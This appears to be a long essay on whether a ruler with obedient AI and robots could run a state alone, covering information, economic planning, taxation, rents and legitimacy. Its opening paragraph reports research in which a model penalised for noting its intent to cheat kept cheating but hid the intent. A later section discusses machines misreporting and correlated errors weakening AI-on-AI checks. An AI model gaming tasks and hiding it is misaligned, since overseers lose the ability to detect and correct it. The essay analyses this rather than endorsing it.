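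Punishing a behaviour can make it harder to detect. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI led by Bowen Baker reported that a model often wrote down its intention to cheat in the notes it produced while working on a task. When they penalised it for such notes, it kept cheating but largely stopped writing the intention down. Peng Dehuai's colleagues similarly learned to keep their criticism to themselves after Mao purged him in 1959 for criticising the Great Leap Forward.

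A defender of the near-zero-headcount argument can reply that it assumes obedient machines, and that machines which misreport are not obedient. If obedience includes trying to report accurately and candidly, this does rule out deliberate deception and leaves only honest mistakes. But that assumes much more than machines that fire only when the ruler tells them to. He can see whether a robot has stopped at a checkpoint, while to tell whether a report on rural hospitals is candid, he needs another source of information about them.

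### Checking one machine with another

The ruler could also use a second AI system to inspect the first, though this helps less if both systems make the same mistakes.

Suppose each system misses 5 per cent of false reports. If their errors are independent, two systems will both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of false reports, or one in 400. A third independent system would reduce this to one in 8,000. But suppose that whenever the first system misses a false report, the second has a 60 per cent chance of missing it too. Then both miss 3 per cent, twelve times as many as if their errors were independent. If every system misses the same 3 per cent of false reports, even a hundred systems can't reduce the share missed below 3 per cent.

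Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of them. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. This isn't surprising, because developers train models in similar ways on much the same text. The overlap could be worse among models trained in one country, because the ruler's propaganda would be in all their training data.

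A careful ruler could reduce this problem by buying systems from different developers, training them on different data, and giving one satellite images and another the railway's freight records. He could also plant false reports to see how many his inspectors caught. These methods work well for grain, patients and missing money, where the reports describe physical facts. But public opinion can't be measured physically, and every inspector would have to question the same frightened people.

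Such a ruler would still lack some sources of information that more open countries have. Newspapers investigate matters the government never thought to ask about. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the absence of a free press helped China's famine last three years, since it left the government misinformed and spared it public pressure. Elections with a secret ballot count discontented people without exposing them. Prices, where the ruler lets them move, show what is scarce. These sources are often wrong, but usually not in the same ways as the ministry, because the people who supply the information have their own reasons for speaking.

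Machines could perhaps imitate some of this. The ruler might set up an AI newspaper to find and publish scandals. Readers could then correct its mistakes, but they would also learn how many other people shared their complaints. A ruler has good reason to fear that if his people are in the position of Kuran's workers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) makes the same point about public information in general, from which citizens learn about the regime and about what other citizens know and are likely to do. If he kept the newspaper to himself, it could not start a protest, but he would lose the readers' corrections, and he is the person least able to tell whether its stories are true.

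## Managing the economy

A ruler whose machines can weigh the grain in every barn still needs a way to decide who gets it, how much land to sow next year, and whether the country's steel should go into tractors or police robots. He could own the farms and factories and have AI run them according to a single plan. Or he could leave those decisions to private owners and their customers, and govern the market by providing a currency, contract law and courts.

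Economists have argued for a century about whether a planner can match a market, and AI has revived the debate. Most of these economists assume that an economy should serve everyone, which a single ruler may not want. Relying on markets would give him a different problem, because nobody could stop him from taking what the owners built.

### The calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the debate in 1920 with an argument against state ownership of industry. It runs roughly as follows.

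1. There are several ways to make almost anything. An engineer can build a bridge from steel or from concrete.
2. To choose sensibly, she has to compare tonnes of steel with tonnes of cement and hours of welding, so she needs a common unit.
3. Market prices supply that unit, because the price of steel reflects what other people would pay to use it for something else.
4. Steel and welding machines get such prices only when separate owners buy and sell them.
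5. If the state owns them all, nobody trades them, and the planner can't tell which bridge wastes less.

In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could find usable prices by trial and error. The board would announce a price for steel and tell factory managers to produce as cheaply as they could. It would then raise the price if steel ran short and lower it if steel piled up. Lange later thought that a computer could replace the trials. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes him as saying that a computer would solve the equations "in less than a second" and describing the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

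Friedrich Hayek, Mises's ally, had already objected in 1945 that somebody must supply the numbers in those equations. People on the spot know things like which cargo ships are sailing half-empty and what spare stock can fill a gap in supplies, two of Hayek's examples. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) updates the first example to lorries. People often can't put such knowledge into words, and it may be out of date by the afternoon. Prices let them act on it without reporting it to anyone. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why.

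### What a faster computer can fix

The arithmetic of planning is no longer much of an obstacle. A planner can start from a table of what each industry needs from the others. If x is total output and d is what should reach final users, then

x = Ax + d

where A records how much of each product goes into making one unit of every other. If mining a tonne of coal burns 0.2 tonnes of coal, the mines must produce 125 tonnes to deliver 100. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, solved a system of this kind with 2,600 industries in less than a hundredth of a second. Real economies have millions of products, but each product uses only some of the others. With ten million products and a hundred direct inputs each, 90 rounds of the calculation would take about 90 billion multiplications, which is a few minutes' work for one good computer.

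That removes the objection that nobody could do the calculations, at least for a static plan with fixed recipes. Even with a faster computer, the planner would still need to find out where the numbers in A come from, who has reason to falsify them, and which recipes nobody has tried yet, and to decide whose wants d should represent.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI also weakens Hayek's point about local knowledge. They model a headquarters and its local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run each café. If a manager can't pass on what she knows, she should own the café, because she will then put more effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes. If AI can turn her knowledge into data, headquarters can use it too, and the benefits of coordinating the cafés may outweigh the effort lost when she doesn't own hers.

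The result depends on how much headquarters can handle. Suppose it can process information from only K of its N cafés. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and α the share of that value that a manager could realise alone. When the managers are all alike, central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, a headquarters that can process information from ten of them needs coordination to multiply the value of effort by 12. If AI lets it process information from all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Walmart, whose head office used each store's sales data to decide what that store would stock.

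Avi Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI can also move knowledge from the centre to local businesses. A café owner in a chain could use good AI to do the forecasting and stock control that once required a head office, and might then leave the chain. Goldfarb also questions drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of firms, and he seems right to. Walmart buys its goods at prices set by competition with other buyers, and it would lose money if its plan were bad enough.

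The economist Sinclair Davidson (not the Tom Davidson who co-wrote the Forethought report) makes a related argument in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (2024). He accepts that AI is very good at collating information, but argues that planning within a firm works only because there are markets outside it. A state that owned everything would have no domestic market outside it, though it could still look up world prices for goods such as copper.

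### Critics of AI planning

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu takes a more mixed view in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (Project Syndicate, 2023). He thinks AI challenges Hayek mainly because a few large companies could centralise information within a market economy. He calls the case for AI planning a superficial critique of Hayek, who cared about creating information as well as processing it.

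Acemoglu also worries about who controls the plan. In his Project Syndicate article, he argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible. On this view, bad arithmetic did not cause the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, in which five million people died. Historians disagree about how much Stalin knew. But if Acemoglu is right, a better planning computer would only have helped Stalin find more grain.

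In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Zou (2025) accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, but insists that prediction differs from discovery and simulated prices from market prices. A system trained on past sales might predict next week's demand for umbrellas very well, but it has much less to go on with a product nobody has ever sold. A planner could answer that he would open a few trial shops, as companies do. Whether this worked would depend on how many ideas he let people or machines try, and on whether he dropped the failures, more than on computing power.

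Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* claims that AI planning is impossible in principle. He argues that an economy can't adapt without entrepreneurs setting new goals, and that AI systems and governments can only pursue goals that come from somebody else. This argument looks weak, because Martinelli himself describes entrepreneurs as inventing intermediate goals to make a profit. In his example, someone decides to import copper and therefore starts to care about shipping in the Suez Canal. An AI system with a general instruction to make money could do the same. He replies that artificial general intelligence is probably impossible, but anyone who assumes full substitution has already rejected that premise.

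### A planner that won every time

Fernández Salguero's simulation is a recent attempt to compare planning and markets directly, using artificial economies with 150 industries, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner sees demand with some error, works out what each industry must produce, and gives priority to essential goods. In the market, firms adjust output to expected profits, and prices rise or fall with shortages over ten rounds. A second market has smoother prices and a larger automatic reserve of goods.

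A separate part of the program scores each system on eleven kinds of harm, including shortages, inequality, corruption and violations of rights. Lower scores are better.

| | Planner | Market | Market with larger reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, ten main economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Average score, five further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Essential demand unmet in a simulated fuel crisis | 8% | 78% | 67% |

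The planner won in every economy, including a hundred extra ones, and a search for conditions that would make it lose found none. The same paper explains why these results are weak evidence about real planning. The program assigns firms to industries at random, and in a typical economy about two-fifths of industries get no firm at all. No firm can enter those industries later, however high the price goes. The planner has instructions to protect essential supplies, while the markets have no equivalent. The program also sets the planner's rights violations to zero, whatever it does.

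The scoring also ignores the goods that industries use up in production. In the coal example, suppose the mines can produce only 110 tonnes. They would burn 22 and deliver 88, but the program would compare 110 with the 100 that customers wanted and record no shortage.

Fernández Salguero concedes that the experiment is "not yet a common discovery problem". The planner starts with the full table of what each industry needs, which the firms neither know nor use. Nobody in the simulation can invent a product or find a better recipe. The paper's title also describes a test of polycentric planning, meaning several planning centres with some authority of their own, but the program has only one planner. The simulation shows that a planner ordered to protect essential goods can do so when it knows the recipes, but it doesn't test Hayek's objection.

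### When one person's wants define success

Martinelli requires a plan to give everyone what they would have bought in a free market. Making 500 cars for a town of 1,000 people isn't enough, because each person must get the particular car they would have chosen, or whatever they would have bought instead. He says that entrepreneurs are indispensable if the aim is to satisfy everyone's own preferences. A ruler with other aims doesn't have to meet this standard.

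A single goal also makes Mises's problem much easier. Suppose the ruler wants as many drones as possible and has 100 tonnes of copper and 150 units of power. One method uses two tonnes of copper and one unit of power per drone, while another uses one tonne and three units. The best plan makes 30 drones by the first method and 40 by the second, which uses all the copper and power. One more tonne of copper would allow 0.4 more drones, and one more unit of power would allow 0.2. These figures work as prices. If an engineer proposes to save a tonne of copper by using three more units of power, the planner should refuse, because the saved copper would allow 0.4 more drones but the extra power used would mean 0.6 fewer. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed this kind of calculation, which needs no market in copper.

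It does need known methods and a ruler who can say what he wants. If he wants both drones and a hospital, he must decide how many drones he would give up for the hospital. Machines could learn such trade-offs from his decisions, but they would face the same difficulties as in any attempt to learn his wishes.

If machines also did all the production, most of the incentive problem would disappear. Human managers understate what a factory can make to get an easier target, which honest machines would not do. Local knowledge would matter less too, because the machine that detected the half-empty lorry could report it at once or fill it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some local decisions even in an economy run entirely by AI, since signals take time to travel and nobody can foresee every situation. But local decisions don't require independent owners, since the ruler could own an AI-run harbour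 crane that chooses which container to lift next.

Discovery remains difficult for any planner, because nobody knows whether a new battery will work until someone builds it. The ruler could set ten teams of machines to work on rival designs, but teams running similar models might miss the same possibilities. In a market, a stubborn investor can keep funding an idea with her own money after everyone else has rejected it, and her firm closes when the money runs out. Under the ruler's plan, continuing a rejected project and closing a failed one both depend on him or on rules he can change.

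If the ruler cares about his subjects or needs their cooperation, what they want matters again. Machines could probably plan a flat, a diet and a clinic for every family without much trouble. Giving people lives they would choose is a much harder planning problem, and the one Hayek and Lange were arguing about.

### Why owners hold back

The ruler might prefer to keep markets, which would give him prices, products he had never thought of, and fewer decisions to make. But as Gogoll (2026) notes in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, Hayek's price system presupposes competition and property rights, and a property right is worth less if it doesn't bind the most powerful person in the country.

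Economists call this a commitment problem. A ruler who wants a power station built has good reason to promise that its owner can keep it. Once it is running, he could seize it and take all its earnings. Even a sincere promise may not persuade the owner to build, because she knows that the ruler could later change his mind or that his successor could break the promise.

A plant that costs 100 and earns 12 a year for 20 years has earnings worth about 150 today at 5 per cent interest. If the chance of seizure is h each year, the owner still has the plant after t years with probability (1 − h)^t. To value the plant, she multiplies each year's 12 by that probability, discounts it at 5 per cent and adds up the results.

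| Yearly chance of seizure | Chance she still owns it after ten years | Years of earnings she can expect | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 20.0 | 150 |
| 2% | 82% | 16.3 | 126 |
| 5% | 60% | 12.2 | 99 |
| 10% | 35% | 7.9 | 69 |
| 20% | 11% | 4.0 | 38 |

A one-in-twenty risk of seizure each year makes the plant worth slightly less than it costs, so she doesn't build it, even if the ruler never intended to seize anything. This risk deters quick trades less. A merchant who buys stock for 100 and sells it a year later for 120 can expect about 103 in today's money even with a 10 per cent risk. A country whose ruler nobody trusts may therefore have busy street markets but hardly any private power stations.

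The economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that England's revolution of 1688 made the Crown's promises believable by giving Parliament control over royal finances. The government paid 14 per cent on long-term loans in 1693 and 3 per cent by the 1730s. But the economic historian Gregory Clark found no matching change in the returns on private investment, so the revolution may have reassured the state's lenders more than it reassured landowners or manufacturers.

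The theory has more trouble explaining China, where private firms invested heavily for decades under a party that no court can overrule. High profits are probably part of the reason. In the example above, a plant that earned 25 a year instead of 12 would still be worth 143 with a 10 per cent risk of seizure. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, became very rich under this system, and Conversable Economist quotes his prediction that big data would make a planned economy possible. He criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in October 2020, and less than two weeks later the authorities stopped a share sale of more than $30 billion by his payments company, Ant Group. No court could have prevented them from confiscating the company too, although they did not do so.

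A ruler can also build a reputation for respecting property. If he seizes one plant, he frightens the owners of all the others, so he may gain more by taxing plants than by seizing them. The economist Mancur Olson pointed out that this restraint depends on how long a ruler expects to stay in power. Automated force could strengthen it, since a ruler who fears no coup can be patient. But automated force also leaves owners unable to threaten him with a revolt, and his age still limits how long he can expect to rule.

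Obedient machines can't by themselves guarantee investors that the ruler won't seize their property. He could order the machines to refuse any later command to do so, but this would protect investors only if he couldn't cancel the order, and then his machines would no longer obey him on that subject. He might accept that limit in exchange for investment, but investors would need some way to check that the machines would refuse.

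### A ruler who owns the machines

A defender of the near-zero-headcount argument can reply that a ruler who owns the automated factories doesn't need private investors, so he doesn't have to convince them that he won't seize their assets. If machines can build more machines, he can invest their output directly, and the commitment problem mostly disappears inside the country. This reply seems largely right under full substitution.

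Before then, he has to acquire the factories. He could seize existing ones, but owners who saw this coming would stop repairing them and move what they could abroad, starting with money and software. He would also still need skilled people, who would have a similar fear. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralised control can weaken people's incentive to invest in their own skills. A student has less reason to spend five years learning to maintain chip-making equipment if the ruler can set her pay afterwards and forbid her to leave.

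Foreign suppliers remain a problem as long as the ruler can't make everything himself. A company that builds a chip factory in his territory faces the same risk as the owner in the table, so it may demand payment in advance or a much higher return, and foreign lenders will make similar demands. The company could also keep the factory dependent on software and parts that it controls from abroad. Seizing the factory would then gain the ruler little, so the company might build where a local investor would not, but it would also be able to shut the factory down.

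## Where the money comes from

A ruler has to pay for spare parts, electricity and whatever staff he keeps. He can tax what his subjects earn. He can collect rents, which are income from something scarce that brings in far more than it costs to run, such as an oilfield or a canal. Or he can live on what his own automated factories produce. The choice affects how easily his subjects can cut off his income and whether he has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and educated.

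| Source | What the ruler needs | What can reduce it | What he gains from healthy, educated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on work | People who earn, and records of what they earn | Subjects hide income, work less or leave | More tax |
| Rents | A guarded site, some skilled workers, foreign buyers | Prices fall, the resource runs out, or buyers stay away | A little, through the few workers he needs |
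| Automated production | Machines, power, materials and parts | Suppliers stop deliveries, or rivals sell the same goods for less | Nothing, once machines do all the work |

### Why people pay their taxes

The political scientist Margaret Levi, in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), described most taxpaying as quasi-voluntary compliance. People choose to pay, but they know the state may punish them if it catches them evading. Levi argued that they keep choosing to pay as long as they believe the ruler will keep his side of the bargain and other people are paying too. This saves the ruler a great deal of money, because he has to pursue only the minority who don't pay.

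Punishment alone doesn't seem to explain how much tax people pay. Suppose a taxpayer can hide $1,000 of tax, has a 0.5 per cent chance of an audit, and would have to pay the tax plus a 75 per cent penalty if caught. Her expected loss from cheating is 0.005 × $1,750, or $8.75. Yet Americans paid 85 per cent of the federal tax they owed for 2022 voluntarily and on time, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. The rest came to $696 billion, of which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) expected to collect about $90 billion later.

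But for most income the chance of getting caught is far higher than 0.5 per cent. An American employer reports each worker's pay to the IRS and withholds tax from it, so software can spot a false return without an audit. According to Johnson, taxpayers report wages with 99 per cent accuracy. They leave out about 55 per cent of income that nobody else reports, such as that from some farms, rented property and small businesses. IRS (2023) states that third-party reporting significantly raises compliance and withholding raises it further.

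These figures suggest that people are less willing to pay than the 85 per cent implies. Still, they declare about 45 per cent of the income that third parties rarely report, although few of them will ever face an audit. Both Levi's theory and an exaggerated fear of auditors can explain this. The figures are also less certain than they look. According to the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024), the largest parts of the estimate assume that people comply as they did in 2014–2016, and the estimate excludes illegal activities.

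Audits are slow and need skilled staff, but the Congressional Research Service's *Unpaid Federal Taxes and the Federal Tax Gap* (2023) reports that most estimates suggest extra spending on enforcement brings in more than twice its cost. The United States has recently been cutting that spending. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *IRS Staffing Cuts Will Reduce Revenues, Driving Deficits Higher* reports that the IRS lost 28,312 employees between January 2025 and March 2026. It cites a forecast by the Budget Lab at Yale that losing 22,000 would cost the government a net $198 billion over ten years, or $9 million per job. The results so far are unclear. Treasury officials said that enforcement revenue rose by 12 per cent in the first five months of the 2026 fiscal year, but the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* points out that audits often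 take years to bring in money.

AI could do much of the auditors' work, and a ruler who reads every bank record could extend third-party reporting to nearly all income. He could also deduct tax from people's accounts as they earn income. In the United States, about 13 per cent of the tax owed remains unpaid after late payments, so collecting all of it would increase revenue by only about 15 per cent. The increase would be larger in a country where most people trade in cash.

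Automated collection could also satisfy one of Levi's two conditions, since people would know that their neighbours were paying. It would not satisfy the other, because nobody could hold the ruler to his side of the bargain. Subjects who thought he was wasting their money could no longer hide their income, but they could reduce the amount he could tax by taking fewer shifts, swapping work with friends or emigrating.

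### The stationary bandit

A purely selfish ruler who lives on taxes still has a reason to provide public services. Olson developed this idea in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) after reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed his territory heavily, but he also used his army to suppress bandits, and most people there seem to have preferred him to the bandits.

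A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves behind will go to the next bandit. His victims therefore have little reason to produce anything worth stealing. If one bandit settles down and keeps the others out, he can collect more over the years by taking only part of each harvest, because farmers who can keep the rest will plant more. He also gains by building a road or draining a marsh if the larger harvest brings in more extra tax than the work costs.

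Olson called this stake in the whole country's output an "encompassing interest". It gives the ruler a reason to provide services, though fewer than would be best for everyone. If he takes a third of all income, he pays the full cost of a road but receives only a third of the benefit. He will therefore stop spending when another dollar of services would add less than three dollars to national income. He will also set the tax rate that brings in the most revenue, since he doesn't care about the income that people lose.

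In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, McGuire and Olson (1996) put the theory into mathematical form. They proved that a ruling majority always takes less from the rest of society than an autocrat would, because its members also earn a living in the market, which is damaged by the taxes it imposes.

### A model with machines in it

A much simpler model shows what happens to such a ruler's spending when machines arrive. All its numbers are illustrative. Let G be the quantity of public services, v the productivity of human labour relative to today, c the cost of one unit of services, and t the ruler's share of what people produce. Human output is

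20v√G

The square root means that services help less and less as people get more of them. The first clinic in a district matters more than the tenth. The ruler chooses G to maximise his share of output minus the cost of services:

t × 20v√G − cG

He adds services until one more unit would bring in exactly what it costs. That happens when 10tv/√G = c, so

G = (10tv/c)²

The table gives the results when the ruler takes half of output (t = 0.5).

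| Situation | v | c | Services (G) | Human output | What people keep | Ruler's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 1 | 25 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Machines make workers more productive | 2 | 1 | 100 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Machines make most human work nearly worthless | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The same, but AI also makes services cheap | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

When people become a tenth as productive, the ruler cuts services to a hundredth of what they were. If services also become ten times cheaper, he restores them in full, because the level of services he provides depends on the ratio of people's productivity (v) to the cost of services (c).

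Suppose he also owns machines that earn him an income M. His total becomes M plus the expression above. He gets M whatever he spends on clinics, so the best value of G stays the same. In this model, extra income from machines does not itself cut services. Services fall because people produce less, while cheap AI administration tends to raise them.

That result holds only if the ruler can pay for every project that would earn him a profit. If he has a limited amount to invest, a school that returns $1.20 for each dollar will lose out to a data centre that returns $2. Machines may also need the same electricity as the school. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and the cost of a service would then include the income the ruler gives up to provide it. This would keep c high for anything that uses a lot of power or land, even after the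 paperwork became almost free.

In the last row, services are back at 25, but people keep only 5 of what they produce instead of 50. They would have today's schools and clinics but a tenth of today's income, unless the ruler gave them something more. The ruler earns only 2.5 from them, so if keeping order among them cost him more than that each year, a selfish ruler would do better to leave them alone, without taxes or services.

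### The intelligence curse

Several writers on AI think that governments that live on income from AI will neglect their people, as some oil-rich governments do. They compare them to rentier states, which get their money from rents and so need little work or consent from their populations. Kulveit and colleagues reason that a government that needs income tax has to support education and innovation, because they create the incomes it taxes. If AI does most of the work, most of the revenue will come from AI, and the government will have less reason to support either.

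Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after ordinary people largely because people bring in money or can threaten their power. A government that gets nothing back from educated workers has no financial reason to pay for schools, even though parents may always want human teachers. Drago and Laine expect the problem to be worse than in oil states, because AI keeps improving, can't run out, and could also replace the soldiers and officials an oil ruler still needs.

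Drago and Laine's argument combines two changes that the model separates. Oil gives a government new income but leaves farmers and mechanics as productive as before. Labour-replacing AI would bring in new income and also make people's work less valuable. In the model, only the loss of productivity reduces services. This supports their view that AI could be worse than oil, but it also means that a high share of revenue from AI is a poor warning sign by itself.

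A formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood, which Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, reproduce, shows how quickly that share could change. The most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and ε measures how strongly people cut back taxable work when taxes rise. With α = 0.4 and ε = 0.5, the maximum is about 46 per cent of GDP. If machines raise α to 0.9, it drops to about 9.5 per cent. But if GDP has become five times as large in the meantime, 9.5 per cent of it is slightly more money than 46 per cent was before. The government would get most of its revenue from AI and still have as much reason as ever to keep its workers productive.

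A selfish ruler might well expand services for some years. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a path, inspired by economic simulations, on which wages grow at first and then collapse before machines have automated everything. On that path, the ruler would cut services severely once wages collapsed. The cost of services could change at a different time from wages. If AI did a ministry's paperwork well, services would become cheaper, and as long as builders and nurses remained hard to replace, the ruler would still profit from having more of them.

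### What oil did to governments

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil keeps autocrats in power. Michael Ross made the best-known case that it does in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, including outside the Middle East. He suggested that oil lets governments tax little and spend freely, pays for stronger security forces, and brings in wealth without the education and skilled jobs that usually help people organise.

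Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They pointed out that an oil state may differ from its neighbours in many ways unrelated to oil, so they tracked countries over time, some from as early as 1800. On the whole, countries did not become more autocratic as their resource income grew. Many oil autocracies were already autocracies before they found oil.

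Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that averaging over a long period hides a change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most oil production and kept much of the profit. Many governments then nationalised their oil industries, and Andersen and Ross found that oil did make a transition to democracy less likely in the years that followed. If they are right, the effect depends on how much of the money reaches the ruler. Most rulers would rent AI from abroad rather than collect the profits from it, so the rentier comparison would fit them poorly.

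Evidence on what oil rulers do for their subjects is more useful for judging the intelligence curse than the Ross and Haber debate. That debate concerns how governments change hands, which is already settled when a single ruler holds power. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under one autocrat. Between 1995 and 2014, each had natural resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year.

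| | Around 1971 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Oman: child deaths per 1,000 births | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea: infant deaths per 1,000 births | 263 | 109 |

Irwin and colleagues write that most people in oil states such as Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. Oman's figures make that very hard to believe, and they rule out any simple law that rulers with rents neglect their people. Statistical studies don't settle the average effect of rents. Most find that resource income is associated with worse health and education, but Eibl and Hertog note that many of them compare oil states with other countries of the same GDP. Oil inflates GDP, so these studies compare newly rich oil states with countries that have had good hospitals for generations.

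Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear. Oman's rulers faced an organised movement that wanted to overthrow the government, and they used welfare to draw support away from it. Across many countries, oil states that faced such a threat had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than oil states that didn't, though the results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements had no similar effect, probably because better services don't satisfy people who want their own country. Threats also had no similar effect in countries without oil, where rulers had less money to fund both soldiers and schools.

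Oman's poor got hospitals partly because their rulers thought they might lose power. Obedient police robots would remove most of that danger, so a ruler who had them would have less reason to provide for his subjects. Drago and Laine make the same objection, and add that a government that gives welfare out of fear can return to repression later.

### Owning the factories

A ruler can't make more oil, but with machines that build machines he could expand factory production without new workers. High rents depend on scarcity, though, so if every country can run the same factories, competition will push prices down towards what the goods cost to make.

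Owning a lot of machinery might bring a ruler much less money than owning an oilfield. The following figures are invented to show why. Suppose his robots and factories are worth $100 billion and last five years, so he must spend $20 billion a year replacing them. Each year they produce goods that sell for $40 billion and use $15 billion of materials and power, which leaves him $5 billion. If rivals force prices down by 10 per cent, he loses $4 billion of that. For an oil producer who spends $10 on a barrel and sells it for $70, the same price cut would reduce the profit only from $60 to $53.

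The ruler could avoid the problem by using the goods instead of selling them. If his machines grow food, build houses and make drones, the price of those things abroad doesn't matter to him. He would need foreign money only for what the machines can't make, such as advanced chips.

A ruler who has no such machines might tax those that belong to others. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company would pay the government ten cents for every dollar of tokens it sold. Each government would tax the AI used in its own country, so even a country with no AI industry would receive some revenue.

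Collecting the tax would work a little like taxing wages. AI companies can misstate how many tokens they have used, because outsiders see only the final answer, so Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the computers to check the count. These companies would first count tokens from outside the model, then fall back on a standard rate based on average use, and inspect the system if both methods failed. Customers who ran a model on their own machines would escape these checks, which the researchers list as an open problem. They also propose to exempt AI that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. That leaves a fairly narrow tax base, especially if many consumers have lost their jobs.

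A token tax could replace some of the income tax revenue that a single ruler lost to automation, if foreign AI companies paid it rather than withdrew. It would not restore his reason to care about his subjects' work. Kulveit and colleagues worry that when a government mainly hands out wealth from AI instead of collecting taxes from citizens, citizens lose their economic influence over it and it gains influence over them. Irwin and colleagues share this worry and argue that governments should pass token taxes before they lose the incentive to do so.

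### When looking after people no longer pays

Olson admitted that assuming pure self-interest was "much too simple", and most rulers do have other motives. Some have built schools because they believed in educating the masses. After 1959, Fidel Castro's government in Cuba ran a huge literacy campaign, which also spread its politics. Beliefs can also lead rulers to destroy services. In the 1970s, the Khmer Rouge closed Cambodia's schools and emptied its hospitals for a revolution they thought would make the country great.

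If AI made a ruler much richer, providing for his people would at least take a smaller share of his income. Suppose good services for ten million people cost $5,000 each a year, or $50 billion. A ruler with an income of $60 billion would have to give up most of it. If his machines brought in $1 trillion, the same services would take 5 per cent, and if AI also cut their cost to a tenth, they would take 0.5 per cent. Even a ruler who cared only slightly about his people might pay that, perhaps just to avoid being hated.

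A ruler with vast wealth may still not feel rich. Olson observed that autocrats' personal luxuries, such as palaces and shoes, have cost their societies much less than the pursuit of military power, prestige and larger territories. A ruler in an arms race with his neighbours could always find a use for another half of one per cent. His subjects would also depend on him staying generous and on his successor being generous too, since neither would lose money by closing the clinics.

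## Whether the ruler needs to be accepted

A ruler may keep the clinics open to win legitimacy, even if he gains nothing else from them. He hopes the patients will think he has a right to be obeyed and will follow even some orders they dislike.

From outside, legitimacy is easy to confuse with other reasons for obeying. Suppose four neighbours keep to a curfew. The first is afraid of the patrol robots. The second has stayed in after dark for years and no longer thinks about it. The third has noticed fewer burglaries and wants that to continue. Only the fourth thinks the government is entitled to tell her when to be at home. Someone watching the street through a drone would see no difference between them, but the first would probably go out the same evening if the robots broke down, and the third might go out if the burglaries came back.

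### Weber on belief among the staff

Weber distinguished three grounds on which people accept a ruler's claim to authority. Legal authority depends on a belief in rules. A tax inspector can demand money because the law gives her office that power, but nobody has to obey her on other matters. Traditional authority depends on a belief that old customs are sacred, as with a hereditary chief. Charismatic authority depends on devotion to one exceptional person, such as a prophet or a war hero. Weber did not expect to find any of the three in pure form.

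A single ruler with AI would not easily gain legal, traditional or charismatic authority. Legal authority requires the person giving orders to be bound by the rules too, but this ruler can change any rule he likes. Traditional authority takes generations to form. Charismatic authority forms faster, and propaganda can help create it, but people's devotion to one ruler may not pass to his successor.

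Weber thought that pay, custom, affection and principle together were not enough to make a ruler's staff reliable, and that the staff normally also had to believe the ruler was legitimate. He considered the subjects' belief less essential. If the guards share the ruler's interests and the subjects are helpless, Weber wrote, the ruler can drop "even the pretence" of legitimacy towards the subjects. The basis on which the guards accept him still matters, because it shapes how the whole system works.

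Obedient machines would also remove the ruler's need for guards who believe in his right to rule. If he still needs technicians, he can pay or threaten them, but Weber considered a tie based purely on material advantage relatively unstable, and a rival might offer them more.

### What belief saves the ruler

Wherever the ruler wants his subjects' cooperation, their belief that he is entitled to it still leaves him fewer people to pursue, as with taxes. Suppose that in a drought he forbids three million households to water their gardens. If 90 per cent comply because they think he is entitled to ask, he has to pursue 300,000 households, compared with 1.8 million if only 40 per cent do. If pursuing each household costs $20, the higher level of belief saves him $30 million.

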